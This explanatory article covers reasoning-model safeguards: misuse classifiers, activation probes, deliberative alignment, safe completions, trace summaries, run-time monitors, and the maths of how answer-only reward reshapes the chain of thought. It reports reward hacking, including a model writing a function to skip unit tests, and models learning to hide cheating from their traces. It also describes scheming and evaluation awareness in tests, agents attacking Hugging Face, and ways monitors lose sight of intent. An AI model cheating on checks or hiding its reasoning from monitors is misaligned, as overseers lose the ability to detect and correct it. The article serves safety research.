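# Keeping misuse safeguards off the reasoning trace: classifiers, answer-only training and monitors that do not train the model

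## Background: misuse, scheming and the reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before answering. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and others soon had similar models.

Developers value the reasoning trace because it may be the only place where a model reveals that it is deceiving them. They must also stop people from using the model to build weapons or break into computer systems, and they usually do this by training the model until it stops producing forbidden material. The trace is part of the model's output, so if this training is applied to it, the model may learn to keep forbidden subjects out of the trace, and perhaps also the signs of deception that developers hoped to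 find there. One way to avoid this is to put the misuse safeguard elsewhere, in separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, in refusal training that scores only the final answer, in summaries that users see in place of the trace, or in monitors whose findings never influence training.

### How training shapes the trace

Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) describes o1 as an extension of a 2022 prompting trick, telling a model to think step by step. OpenAI added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, each time writing a trace and then an answer. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the answer. Training then makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and that of low-scoring attempts less likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way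 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and drop approaches that were not working.

In the pure form of this training, nobody scores the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It compares the trace to a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally on the way to an output. Training shapes both only through how they help produce a well-scored answer, so both may contain things that the grader would punish in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

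OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives a real example in which a model was asked to complete a partly written code repository so that all its unit tests (small automatic checks) passed. In its trace, the model noted that it could define a function that always skips the tests, wrote out the function, and added, "This should skip all tests." Its answer was a patch containing that function. A careful reader could have caught this trick from the patch alone, but would struggle to find a planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code. When OpenAI had another model, GPT-4o, look for such cheating during training, it caught far more with the trace than with the actions alone.

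Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might be this revealing. The first is necessity. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers and can return to the lower layers only through the text the model has already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through that text, which serves as working memory. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write their reasoning down even on tasks they could complete without doing so. Propensity is a much weaker reason, because training or a change of circumstances could remove it. Even necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace. The incriminating part might not appear, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

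### Misuse and scheming

Misuse means that a user gets harmful help from a model, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack. The user is the adversary, and the harm depends on something useful leaving the system, whether instructions, code or an action the model takes with its tools. Notes on a nerve agent don't help the user if they stay on the developer's server. A safeguard can therefore work by inspecting what enters and leaves the system.

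In scheming, the model itself is the adversary. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". In tests that OpenAI built with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for deception, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. A scheming model's answers can look the same as an honest model's, so inspecting them more closely may not reveal the scheming.

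After OpenAI taught its o3 model to reason from a written set of anti-scheming principles, the model's covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in environments unlike those it had trained in. The model might have stopped scheming, or it might have learned to scheme more carefully. The researchers examined the reasoning traces and found that the training had made the model more aware that it might be under evaluation. When they edited this awareness out of the reasoning, a test they could not have run on the answers alone, covert behaviour increased.

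These were constructed tests, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no evidence its deployed models could suddenly begin harmful scheming. Traces have since been useful in a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

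### Prohibited content in the trace

A model that refuses a harmful request may first work through it in detail. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, includes a request for ways to get round a drug test. Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, set out detailed strategies in its trace and then refused in its answer. In a similar case from *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), a model used its trace to consider a secluded place for physically confronting a neighbour, because there would be fewer witnesses, and then advised against the confrontation in its final answer.

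If users can read the trace, a refusal in the answer comes too late to keep them from seeing harmful content in the trace. *ReasoningShield* (2025) therefore treated the safety of the trace as equal in importance to the safety of the answer, noting that almost all reasoning models then displayed their traces in full. It also found that existing moderation tools were worse at detecting harmful content in traces than in answers. Even if a trace contains nothing a criminal could use, a company will not want users to see its model reasoning about witnesses.

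The direct remedy is to train the trace as well, which *Beyond Safe Answers* does with a method called SaLT-DPO. On one harmful prompt, a model trained with an earlier method, SafeChain, still discussed strategies that a user might act on, while the SaLT-DPO model's reasoning moved towards refusal and harmless alternatives. This is a clear gain in preventing misuse through a visible trace.

Training a model on its reasoning trace to prevent misuse may remove evidence of scheming. The training signal depends on what the model writes, so the model can satisfy it either by abandoning a line of thought or by no longer writing it down. This worry has some experimental support, since a model that OpenAI penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. However, that experiment concerned cheating on code, and it does not by itself show that a model discouraged from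 writing about drugs or weapons will also conceal its own aims. Korbak and colleagues allow that supervising the reasoning could also make models reason more safely, and that developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They ask for more research on the trade-off and do not call for an absolute ban.

### OpenAI's decision to hide o1's trace

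When OpenAI announced o1, it said that a hidden chain of thought, if it was faithful and legible, would let the company "read the mind" of the model, and that it might one day want to monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI wrote that "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". OpenAI also did not want users to see an unaligned chain of thought, so it withheld the raw trace, showed a model-generated summary, and taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

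Another passage of the announcement seems to be in tension with this one. OpenAI reported that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in context, and described "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" as an effective way to teach values. It credited this with better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. On a set of jailbreaks and difficult edge cases, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview. Teaching a model to reason about safety rules looks a lot like training its trace, and OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it distinguished the two.

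OpenAI cited user experience and competitive advantage, as well as the option of monitoring, as reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on that reasoning. As a developer, he disliked the decision because customers paid for reasoning text they could not see and lost the means to check how the model had handled a complex prompt. OpenAI's enforcement added to the suspicion. PC Gamer reported that the company was sending warnings to users who probed o1's reasoning, and that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, received one for telling the model *not* to say anything about its "reasoning trace".

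Hiding the trace serves both motives, so we can't tell from the decision how much each one mattered. The safety argument requires only that nobody train the trace to look acceptable, and hiding the trace helps by removing one reason to do that. Korbak and colleagues noted that visible traces would let users notice and report problems, but could also create heavy pressure to make the reasoning "look safe" to avoid legal and reputational trouble. They did not recommend either showing or hiding traces, and companies still differ in what they show. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how outsiders might verify what AI systems do, OpenAI exposes only summaries, Anthropic has settings that return the raw trace, a summary or neither, and Google shows the full trace in its own console but not to software that calls the model.

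### Monitors, graders, classifiers and monitorability

A monitor is a system, usually another model, that reads a trace, an answer or a record of actions and flags problems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical setup as one frontier agent reviewing another's actions and reasoning. When a monitor flags a problem, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or ask a person to review it.

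A grader's output is used as reward during reinforcement learning, while a monitor's is not. The same model can do either job. GPT-4o was a monitor when it only flagged cheating in OpenAI's training runs, and a grader in the experiment where its flags lowered the reward.

A misuse classifier scores requests or answers for prohibited content and can block them. It works separately from the main model's judgment. It may be a complete model or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations.

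The purpose of protecting reasoning traces is to preserve monitorability. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, use OpenAI's definition of the term: "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions". UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, to cover whether a system is functioning as intended, and allows any available evidence. The most important consideration for misuse safeguards is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its trace. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

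Monitorability is easily confused with visibility (whether anyone discloses the trace) or faithfulness (whether the trace reflects the computation behind the answer). *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) shows how a test can mislead. On a small set of factual questions, a monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the trace had helped.

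The monitorability tax is the performance or computing power that a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning traces informative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a developer who turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its trace much harder to read. OpenAI faced a choice of this sort with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. As Understanding AI explains, Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes each token (a word or part of a word). This seems to make the model more capable, and it may also let the model do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in Astra's system card. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

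Astra can also alter its trace on request far more often than its predecessors, an ability researchers call CoT controllability. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's tests on traces of roughly a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline extends to other models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the AI Security Institute's pre-release testing of frontier models, reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Architecture and scale can make the trace harder to monitor whatever a developer does about misuse, so keeping misuse training off the trace removes at best one of several sources of damage.

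Moving a misuse safeguard off the reasoning trace is worth doing only if the trace stays monitorable and the safeguard still stops a determined person from getting help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The trace may not stay monitorable, because the same network writes both the trace and the answer, and training on one might change the other.

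## The designs, and what each one trains

Whether a misuse safeguard can disturb the reasoning trace depends mostly on whether its verdicts are used to train the model. A classifier that blocks an answer does not change the model, which will reason the same way about the next request. If a developer uses the same verdict as a reward, training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine everything it writes, including the trace. The designs also differ in which text they check and what they can stop.

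### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic's misuse classifiers start from a written policy, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content to restrict and permit. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. The researchers consider the permitted list essential because it keeps the classifier from refusing too many harmless requests.

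A language model turns the constitution into training data. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, write requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and they have a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also add harmless material from outside contractors. Finally, they fine-tune (train further) a language model on all this data to produce the classifier. This process does not train the model that the classifier will protect.

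The original system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the request and was also trained to catch attempts to agree on a code with the main model. The output classifier checked the answer as the main model wrote it. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. The classifier had to predict harm from the start of an answer, because the user had already seen any text written before the stop. The surrounding software also had to stop the answer as soon as the classifier flagged it. One tester appeared to have defeated the system until Anthropic found an error that let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag.

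Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran their classifiers over WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and adjusted the threshold until the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations. This fixes in advance how often the classifier refuses ordinary users, and a better classifier catches more misuse at that refusal rate.

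The same researchers found that a classifier reading only the answer could miss harm that depended on the request. An attacker might tell the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, or scatter the pieces of a question through a long computer program. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, and found that it worked well enough without a separate output classifier. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair.

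To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues first run a smaller classifier on every exchange and pass suspicious ones to the larger classifier. A flag from the smaller classifier leads only to a closer look, so many false alarms are acceptable, and in one version it passed on about 10% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, where a fast classifier first checks only whether the content concerns biology.

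The system can respond to a flag by blocking the exchange or using a fallback (sending the request to a less capable model). Anthropic sends Claude Fable 5's flagged biology requests to Opus 5. After the classifier had stopped many harmless questions, the company rewrote the constitution, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A developer can correct a policy this way without retraining the main model, and so without any risk to its trace.

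### Classifiers that read activations

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again. A probe avoids this by using the activations that the main model has already computed. At each token, Cunningham and colleagues take the activations from every layer as one long list of numbers, *a*, and calculate the probability of harm as

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe adjusts only *w* and *b*, so the main model's weights stay fixed.

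Each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may start with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout this shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, while a confident false alarm raises the training loss sharply, as it should when a single alarm ends the answer. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger a block.

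A probe needs very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. In the system they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45). Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

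A probe that watches only the answer can still respond to something in the reasoning trace, because the activations at each answer token depend on everything the model has written so far. This does not harm the trace as long as the probe's scores are kept out of training. However, some related methods fine-tune the main model on signals from its activations, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest training models to resist obfuscation as future work. Either approach would change the weights that produce the trace, so the safeguard would no longer be entirely outside the model.

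### Deliberative alignment

Refusal training changes the main model's weights. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its first reasoning models, which consists of a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. The supervised stage trains the model on reasoning traces, but OpenAI hides the trace from the grader during reinforcement learning.

In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) began the supervised stage with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They gave it prompts on sensitive subjects, the text of OpenAI's policy on each subject, and instructions to cite the relevant parts of the policy before answering. A judge, another reasoning model with access to the policy, scored each example's prompt, trace and answer together several times. The researchers used the lowest score, since any one reading might miss a fault. They kept the best examples,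 deleted the policy from the prompts, and trained the model to reproduce both the trace and the answer. Because the policy was no longer in the prompt, the model had to learn to recall it.

In one resulting trace, a user asks o1 how to make a convincing disabled parking permit. The model recognises this as a request for help with forgery, recalls that the policy requires a refusal, and refuses.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the same judge supplies the reward but sees only the answer, so this is answer-only training in the strict sense. Guan and colleagues hid the trace from the judge to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning. By contrast, they write that the trace is "directly optimized" in the supervised stage.

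The training changed what the traces contained. Guan and colleagues tested a version of o1-mini on prompts where the right response was a refusal, and found that its trace referred to the correct policy 75% of the time, compared with 27% for a model without safety training. Where the right response was a carefully limited answer, the figures were 91% and 21%. Readers learn more from a trace that cites the rule behind a refusal than from one that doesn't. But a model that has learned what a good safety trace looks like might also write one when something else is driving its answer, and these figures don't rule that out.

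Training the trace helped prevent misuse, which gave OpenAI a practical reason to do it. In further experiments on the o1-mini variant, the researchers included safety data in only the supervised stage or only the reinforcement learning stage. Each version performed between the fully trained model and a model with no safety training. The version with safety data only in reinforcement learning was the closest of these to a pure answer-only design, so dropping the supervised stage would probably have let more misuse through. The researchers also tried putting a summary of all the policies in the prompt of a model without safety training. This changes no weights, but it worked less well than the full training, especially at making the model follow OpenAI's rules on how to phrase a response.

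Reasoning about policy also seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. A version of the model whose safety training included no examples in code or in languages other than English still passed 97% of tests with encoded jailbreaks, about the same as the version trained on everything (95%) and far above the model without safety training (65%). On StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, full-sized o1 scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.37, counting only the most effective tenth of attacks on each prompt. Those two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the method than the experiments on o1-mini.

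### The promise about o1's trace

Taken literally, OpenAI's promise not to train policy compliance onto o1's chain of thought is hard to reconcile with the supervised stage. The model learned from traces that applied OpenAI's policies, and the judge that selected them was told to rate the quality of the chain of thought as well as the answer. Guan and colleagues also report that every o-series model went through the supervised stage, but that OpenAI added the reward from the judge that could not see the trace only for o1 and o3-mini. So o1-preview, the model that users received in September 2024, had gone through the supervised stage, which trains the trace, but had not received the reward designed to avoid training it.

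On a narrower reading, OpenAI kept its word. Teaching a model to consult a rule is different from punishing it for thinking something the rule forbids, and the judge in reinforcement learning could not lower o1's reward for a forbidden thought because it never saw the trace. Supervised training also applies a different kind of pressure from reinforcement learning, because the model copies a fixed set of examples and does not search for what earns reward. In reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts, and if the grader reads the trace, the model may come across wording that satisfies the grader while the behaviour continues.

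OpenAI probably meant the narrower reading, which also fits its later statement, reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, that "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL" (reinforcement learning). But OpenAI promised more than this in the original sentence. The judge may also have filtered out examples in which the model reasoned badly on the way to a good answer, and a developer looking for scheming would want a model to keep writing those traces.

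### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its refusal training for GPT-5. Under the older method, the model earned reward for deciding correctly whether to refuse, so its decision depended heavily on how a request sounded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked o3 for the specifications of an electrical circuit to ignite a material used in fireworks. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

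Safe-completion training grades what the answer would enable someone to do. It keeps the supervised stage, in which the model learns from complete traces and answers, but the examples now teach it to choose among a full answer, an answer limited to safe generalities, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The larger change is in reinforcement learning. One reward model gives the answer a safety score, *s*, and another gives it a helpfulness score, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

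r = h × s

Both reward models see only the prompt and the final answer. A dangerous answer might score h = 1 for helpfulness and s = 0 for safety, and it gets no reward. With invented numbers, a bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, while a refusal that also directs the user to the right safety standards might get 0.6. The model therefore gets the most reward by helping as much as the policy allows.

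Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different safety training methods. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and about as safe as the other model on openly malicious ones. They also found that it was more helpful and that its remaining failures were less severe.

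This reward doesn't depend on what the model writes before its answer. A model can work out a dangerous procedure in its trace, decide to withhold it, and lose no reward. The effect of the supervised stage is still visible in GPT-5's trace on the circuit question, where the model notes that the user wants highly actionable instructions on explosives and plans a polite refusal. Rewarding the answer may also change the trace indirectly, which researchers call spillover.

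Refusal training also builds a policy into a particular model, so a developer who changes the policy has to train the model again, and each round of training could alter its reasoning trace. For example, OpenAI rewrote its guidelines on how to respond to people who talk about self-harm after it had trained o1-preview. Guan and colleagues found that, mainly for this reason, o1-preview followed the new style only 1% of the time, while o1 followed it 92% of the time.

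### Summaries in place of the trace

Answer-only training does not keep harmful material out of a visible trace. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested that developers who want to show policy-compliant reasoning should have a separate model summarise or sanitise the trace, much as OpenAI already did with o1.

In this design, the main model writes its trace and answer as usual. A second model then writes a summary of the trace, which is all the user sees of the reasoning. This can keep dangerous details in the trace from reaching the user, but it doesn't affect the answer, so a developer still needs classifiers or refusal training for that. The second model could also let something harmful through, so it would make sense to run an output classifier on the summaries. Summarizing the trace does not change the main model's weights.

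The protection would weaken if a company let the summaries influence training. If it used users' ratings of the displayed reasoning as reward for the main model, the model would learn to write traces that produce pleasing summaries, which would indirectly train it to look acceptable. Even without such a reward, monitors looking for scheming need the raw trace, because a summarizer told to leave out policy violations may also leave out signs of deception.

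OpenAI recommended against "strong optimization pressure" on reasoning traces, but did not rule out all training on them. It reported that light pressure could make models more capable and better aligned. It still urged extreme caution even with light pressure, because it thought a developer would struggle to tell in practice when a model had started hiding its intentions.

### Monitors that do not supply reward

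A run-time monitor reads the raw trace while the model is working or soon afterwards. OpenAI uses one with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a system of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task can continue. If another company's software is calling the model directly, the task stops.

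OpenAI also describes monitoring in stages, because reading every trace with a large model would take a lot of computing power. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for problems such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

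OpenAI built these monitors mainly to catch a model acting without authorisation, but a trace can also reveal misuse. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a user used a simple cipher to ask o1 for a payment method that the police could not track. The model decoded the message in its trace and then refused. A monitor with access to the trace would have seen the request in plain English, even though it was scrambled in the prompt.

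In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should never train a model on a method, such as a monitor, that they use to detect its misbehavior, because the model will learn to defeat that method. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares a trace that nobody punishes to a person's private thoughts. Developers have sometimes broken thezvi's rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have had access to traces during training.

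A monitor can also affect training even when no grader sees the reasoning trace. If it stops an agent halfway through a training task because of something in the trace, the unfinished task will usually earn no reward, so the model learns to avoid the reasoning that set off the monitor. A developer can prevent this by discarding interrupted attempts instead of scoring them as failures.

Developers also act on what monitors find. In the March 2025 work, OpenAI watched a model discover two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all its training environments. Staff fixed the bugs that made the cheating possible, which removed the reward for cheating and put no pressure on the trace. It would have been riskier to keep changing the training until the monitor stopped flagging cheating, since a model that had learned to hide its cheating would also pass that test. Selecting models this way puts much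 less pressure on the trace than a reward on every attempt, because it acts only when a developer chooses between versions of a model. It is also harder to rule out, since few developers would ignore their monitors' findings.

### The designs compared

| Design | Text it reads | Does it change the main model's weights? | Expected route to a monitorability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, output and exchange classifiers | Request, answer or both | No | None, unless developers reuse the verdicts as reward |
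| Activation probes | No text; the main model's activations | No | None, unless developers train the model on the probe's scores |
| Supervised stage of deliberative alignment and safe completions | Request, trace and answer | Yes | Direct: the model imitates selected traces that reason about policy |
| Reinforcement learning on the answer | Request and answer | Yes | Spillover from the answer to the trace |
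| Trace summariser or sanitiser | Trace | No | None for the raw trace; people who see only the summary lose evidence |
| Run-time monitor | Trace and actions | No | Accidental grading, zero reward for interrupted attempts, or retraining until alarms stop |

### Several designs in one deployment

Developers combine these designs. To address misuse of Astra, OpenAI relies on trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the whole system, and later detection of abusive users. Some of the classifiers read activations, a method OpenAI introduced for cyber misuse with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also uses run-time monitoring in case the model itself acts without authorisation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as an additional layer behind alignment training, and reports that it covers all external use of Astra with tools and requires significant computing power.

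The classifiers have not led OpenAI to rely less on refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model's responses with system-level safeguards switched off, so that the model's own behaviour has to meet the company's standard. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques that its announcement does not describe. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem high-risk, so even a safeguard that depends on who is asking works partly through the weights.

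Some of Anthropic's research could justify relying more heavily on classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers guarding two different Claude models. They judged the comparison fair because Sharma and colleagues had shown that a system's resistance to jailbreaks depended mainly on its classifiers. If this holds generally, a developer could train refusals lightly, affect the reasoning trace less, and rely on classifiers to prevent most misuse. However, the evidence comes from jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it applies to a model that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the separate classifiers, leaving only the safeguards trained into the model.

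## Theory: how a reward on the answer reaches the reasoning

In answer-only training, the grader receives only the answer, but the training algorithm still adjusts the weights that produced the reasoning trace. The standard equation for this kind of training shows how a score on the answer changes the trace.

### The policy gradient

Let x be the user's request, z the trace, y the answer, and R(y) the reward, which depends on the answer alone. The model writes the trace with probability p(z|x) and then the answer with probability p(y|x,z). Training tries to raise the average reward, J. To do this it needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest:

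∇J = E[ R(y) × ( ∇log p(z|x) + ∇log p(y|x,z) ) ]

E means the average over the model's own attempts. The bracket holds a sum because the probability of a whole attempt is p(z|x) times p(y|x,z), and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The trace term, ∇log p(z|x), is the direction of parameter change that makes this trace more likely, and the answer term, ∇log p(y|x,z), is the direction that makes this answer more likely after this trace. The reward multiplies both terms, so it determines how strongly training reinforces the trace even when the grader is given only the answer.

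Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a typical version of this method. Their model makes eight attempts at each task. They score only the final output of each attempt, then subtract the average of the eight scores to get that attempt's advantage. They apply the advantage to every token in the attempt, in both the trace and the answer. Subtracting the average reduces noise in the update without changing its expected direction.

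A research note from July 2025, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, proposes two causes of spillover, one for each term. The trace term produces what the note calls conditional spillover. The answer depends on the trace that precedes it, so some traces lead to approved answers more often than others, and training reinforces those traces. If r(z) is the average reward of the answers that follow trace z, the trace's share of the gradient is

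E[ r(z) × ∇log p(z|x) ]

On average, answer-only training updates the model as if a grader had read each trace z and scored it r(z), the average reward of the answers that follow it. Reasoning models learn to reason well this way, but it becomes a problem when high-scoring traces are less informative than the others.

The answer term produces parametric spillover. It changes the weights to make approved answers more likely, and the model uses the same weights to write the trace, so habits it learns in its answers may carry over to the trace. Korbak and colleagues give the example of training answers to score well with a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people will like), which could put some pressure on the trace. Spillover can happen even if the wording of the trace doesn't affect the answer's score.

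### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model writes two kinds of trace. Candid traces mention something the grader penalizes in an answer, and bland traces leave it out. The model tends to repeat in its answer what it wrote in its trace, so answers that follow candid traces fail more often. The grader gives 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure.

| | Candid trace | Bland trace |
|---|---|---|
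| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Answers that pass | 50% | 90% |
| Average reward | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Advantage | −0.16 | +0.24 |

The mean reward is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (−0.1) = −0.34, and subtracting it from each average reward gives the advantages in the last row.

Now let a single number in the model, the logit ℓ, set the probability of a bland trace, which is σ(ℓ) = 0.4. A small increase in ℓ raises the log-probability of a bland trace at a rate of 0.6 and lowers that of a candid trace at a rate of 0.4. The gradient on ℓ is therefore

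0.4 × 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.16) × (−0.4) = 0.0576 + 0.0384 = 0.096

The gradient is positive, so training makes bland traces more common. One step of size 1 raises their share from 40% to about 42%. The gradient stays positive as long as any candid traces remain, so with enough steps candid traces almost disappear. By then the overall pass rate has risen from 66% to nearly 90%, although the model is no better at answering after either kind of trace. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the safety training was working.

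The size of the gradient is proportional to the gap between the two pass rates. If the gap were 0.4 percentage points instead of 40, bland traces would still spread, but about a hundred times more slowly. Redwood Research used similar reasoning to estimate that if the trace accounts for a ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, training on N attempts changes the trace about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts in which the trace accounts for all of it. The estimate holds for simple policy gradients with small steps, and Redwood knew of no strong evidence against it in practice. Frontier training runs are so large that even weak pressure on the trace could add up.

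A separate, equally strict classifier would block the same 34% of answers that fail here. It doesn't update the weights, so 60% of the model's traces would stay candid.

### Withholding the penalty and separating the models

Developers usually combine a reward for completing the task with penalties for unwanted content. In the discussion of the July 2025 note, one of the researchers suggested leaving the penalty out of the trace term:

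E[ R_task × ∇log p(z|x) + ( R_task + R_penalty ) × ∇log p(y|x,z) ]

The invented example has no task reward, so this change multiplies the trace term by zero. If ℓ affects only the choice of trace, the gradient on ℓ is also zero and the model keeps writing candid traces 60% of the time. It can still learn to write better answers after them.

In an ordinary model, though, the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so the answer term, which still contains the penalty, can change the trace too. This is the argument for using separate models. In a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, a "mind" model writes the trace and a "face" model reads it and writes the answer, so the answer term changes only the face.

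Separating the models doesn't stop conditional spillover if the mind receives the full reward, because training still reinforces whichever traces help the face score well. In the note's experiments, which separated the models but did not withhold the penalty from the mind, the mind sometimes kept the penalised word in its traces and sometimes lost it. To block both routes, a developer would have to separate the models and train the mind on the task reward alone. The task reward would also have to be free of the penalty's influence. If a helpfulness grader also preferred answers that avoid awkward subjects, some of the pressure on the traces would return.

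Running two models takes more computing power than running one. Both sets of weights must be in memory, and the face has to process the whole trace before it can start writing. The researchers estimate that the two models need at most twice the usual computing power. Their training runs took 30% longer with two models of equal size, before any attempt to make the runs efficient. A smaller face would need less computing power.

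Separating the mind from the face also has a safety drawback. If the mind, which writes the reasoning, never receives the penalty, the penalty cannot teach it to reason about the rules. OpenAI attributed much of o1's resistance to jailbreaks to the model's reasoning about OpenAI's rules. Without that training, the developer would have to rely more on the face, which writes the answer, or on classifiers to stop misuse.

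Some models may need less separation than others. One commenter on the note expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between trace and answer, and suspected that the small model in these experiments, Qwen3-4B, hardly did so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) shows that models can routinely leave something out of their answers while still writing it in their traces. It examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and the reverse almost never happened. The researchers did not train these models to avoid mentioning hints, so this is not a test of spillover.

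### Conflicting, orthogonal and aligned rewards

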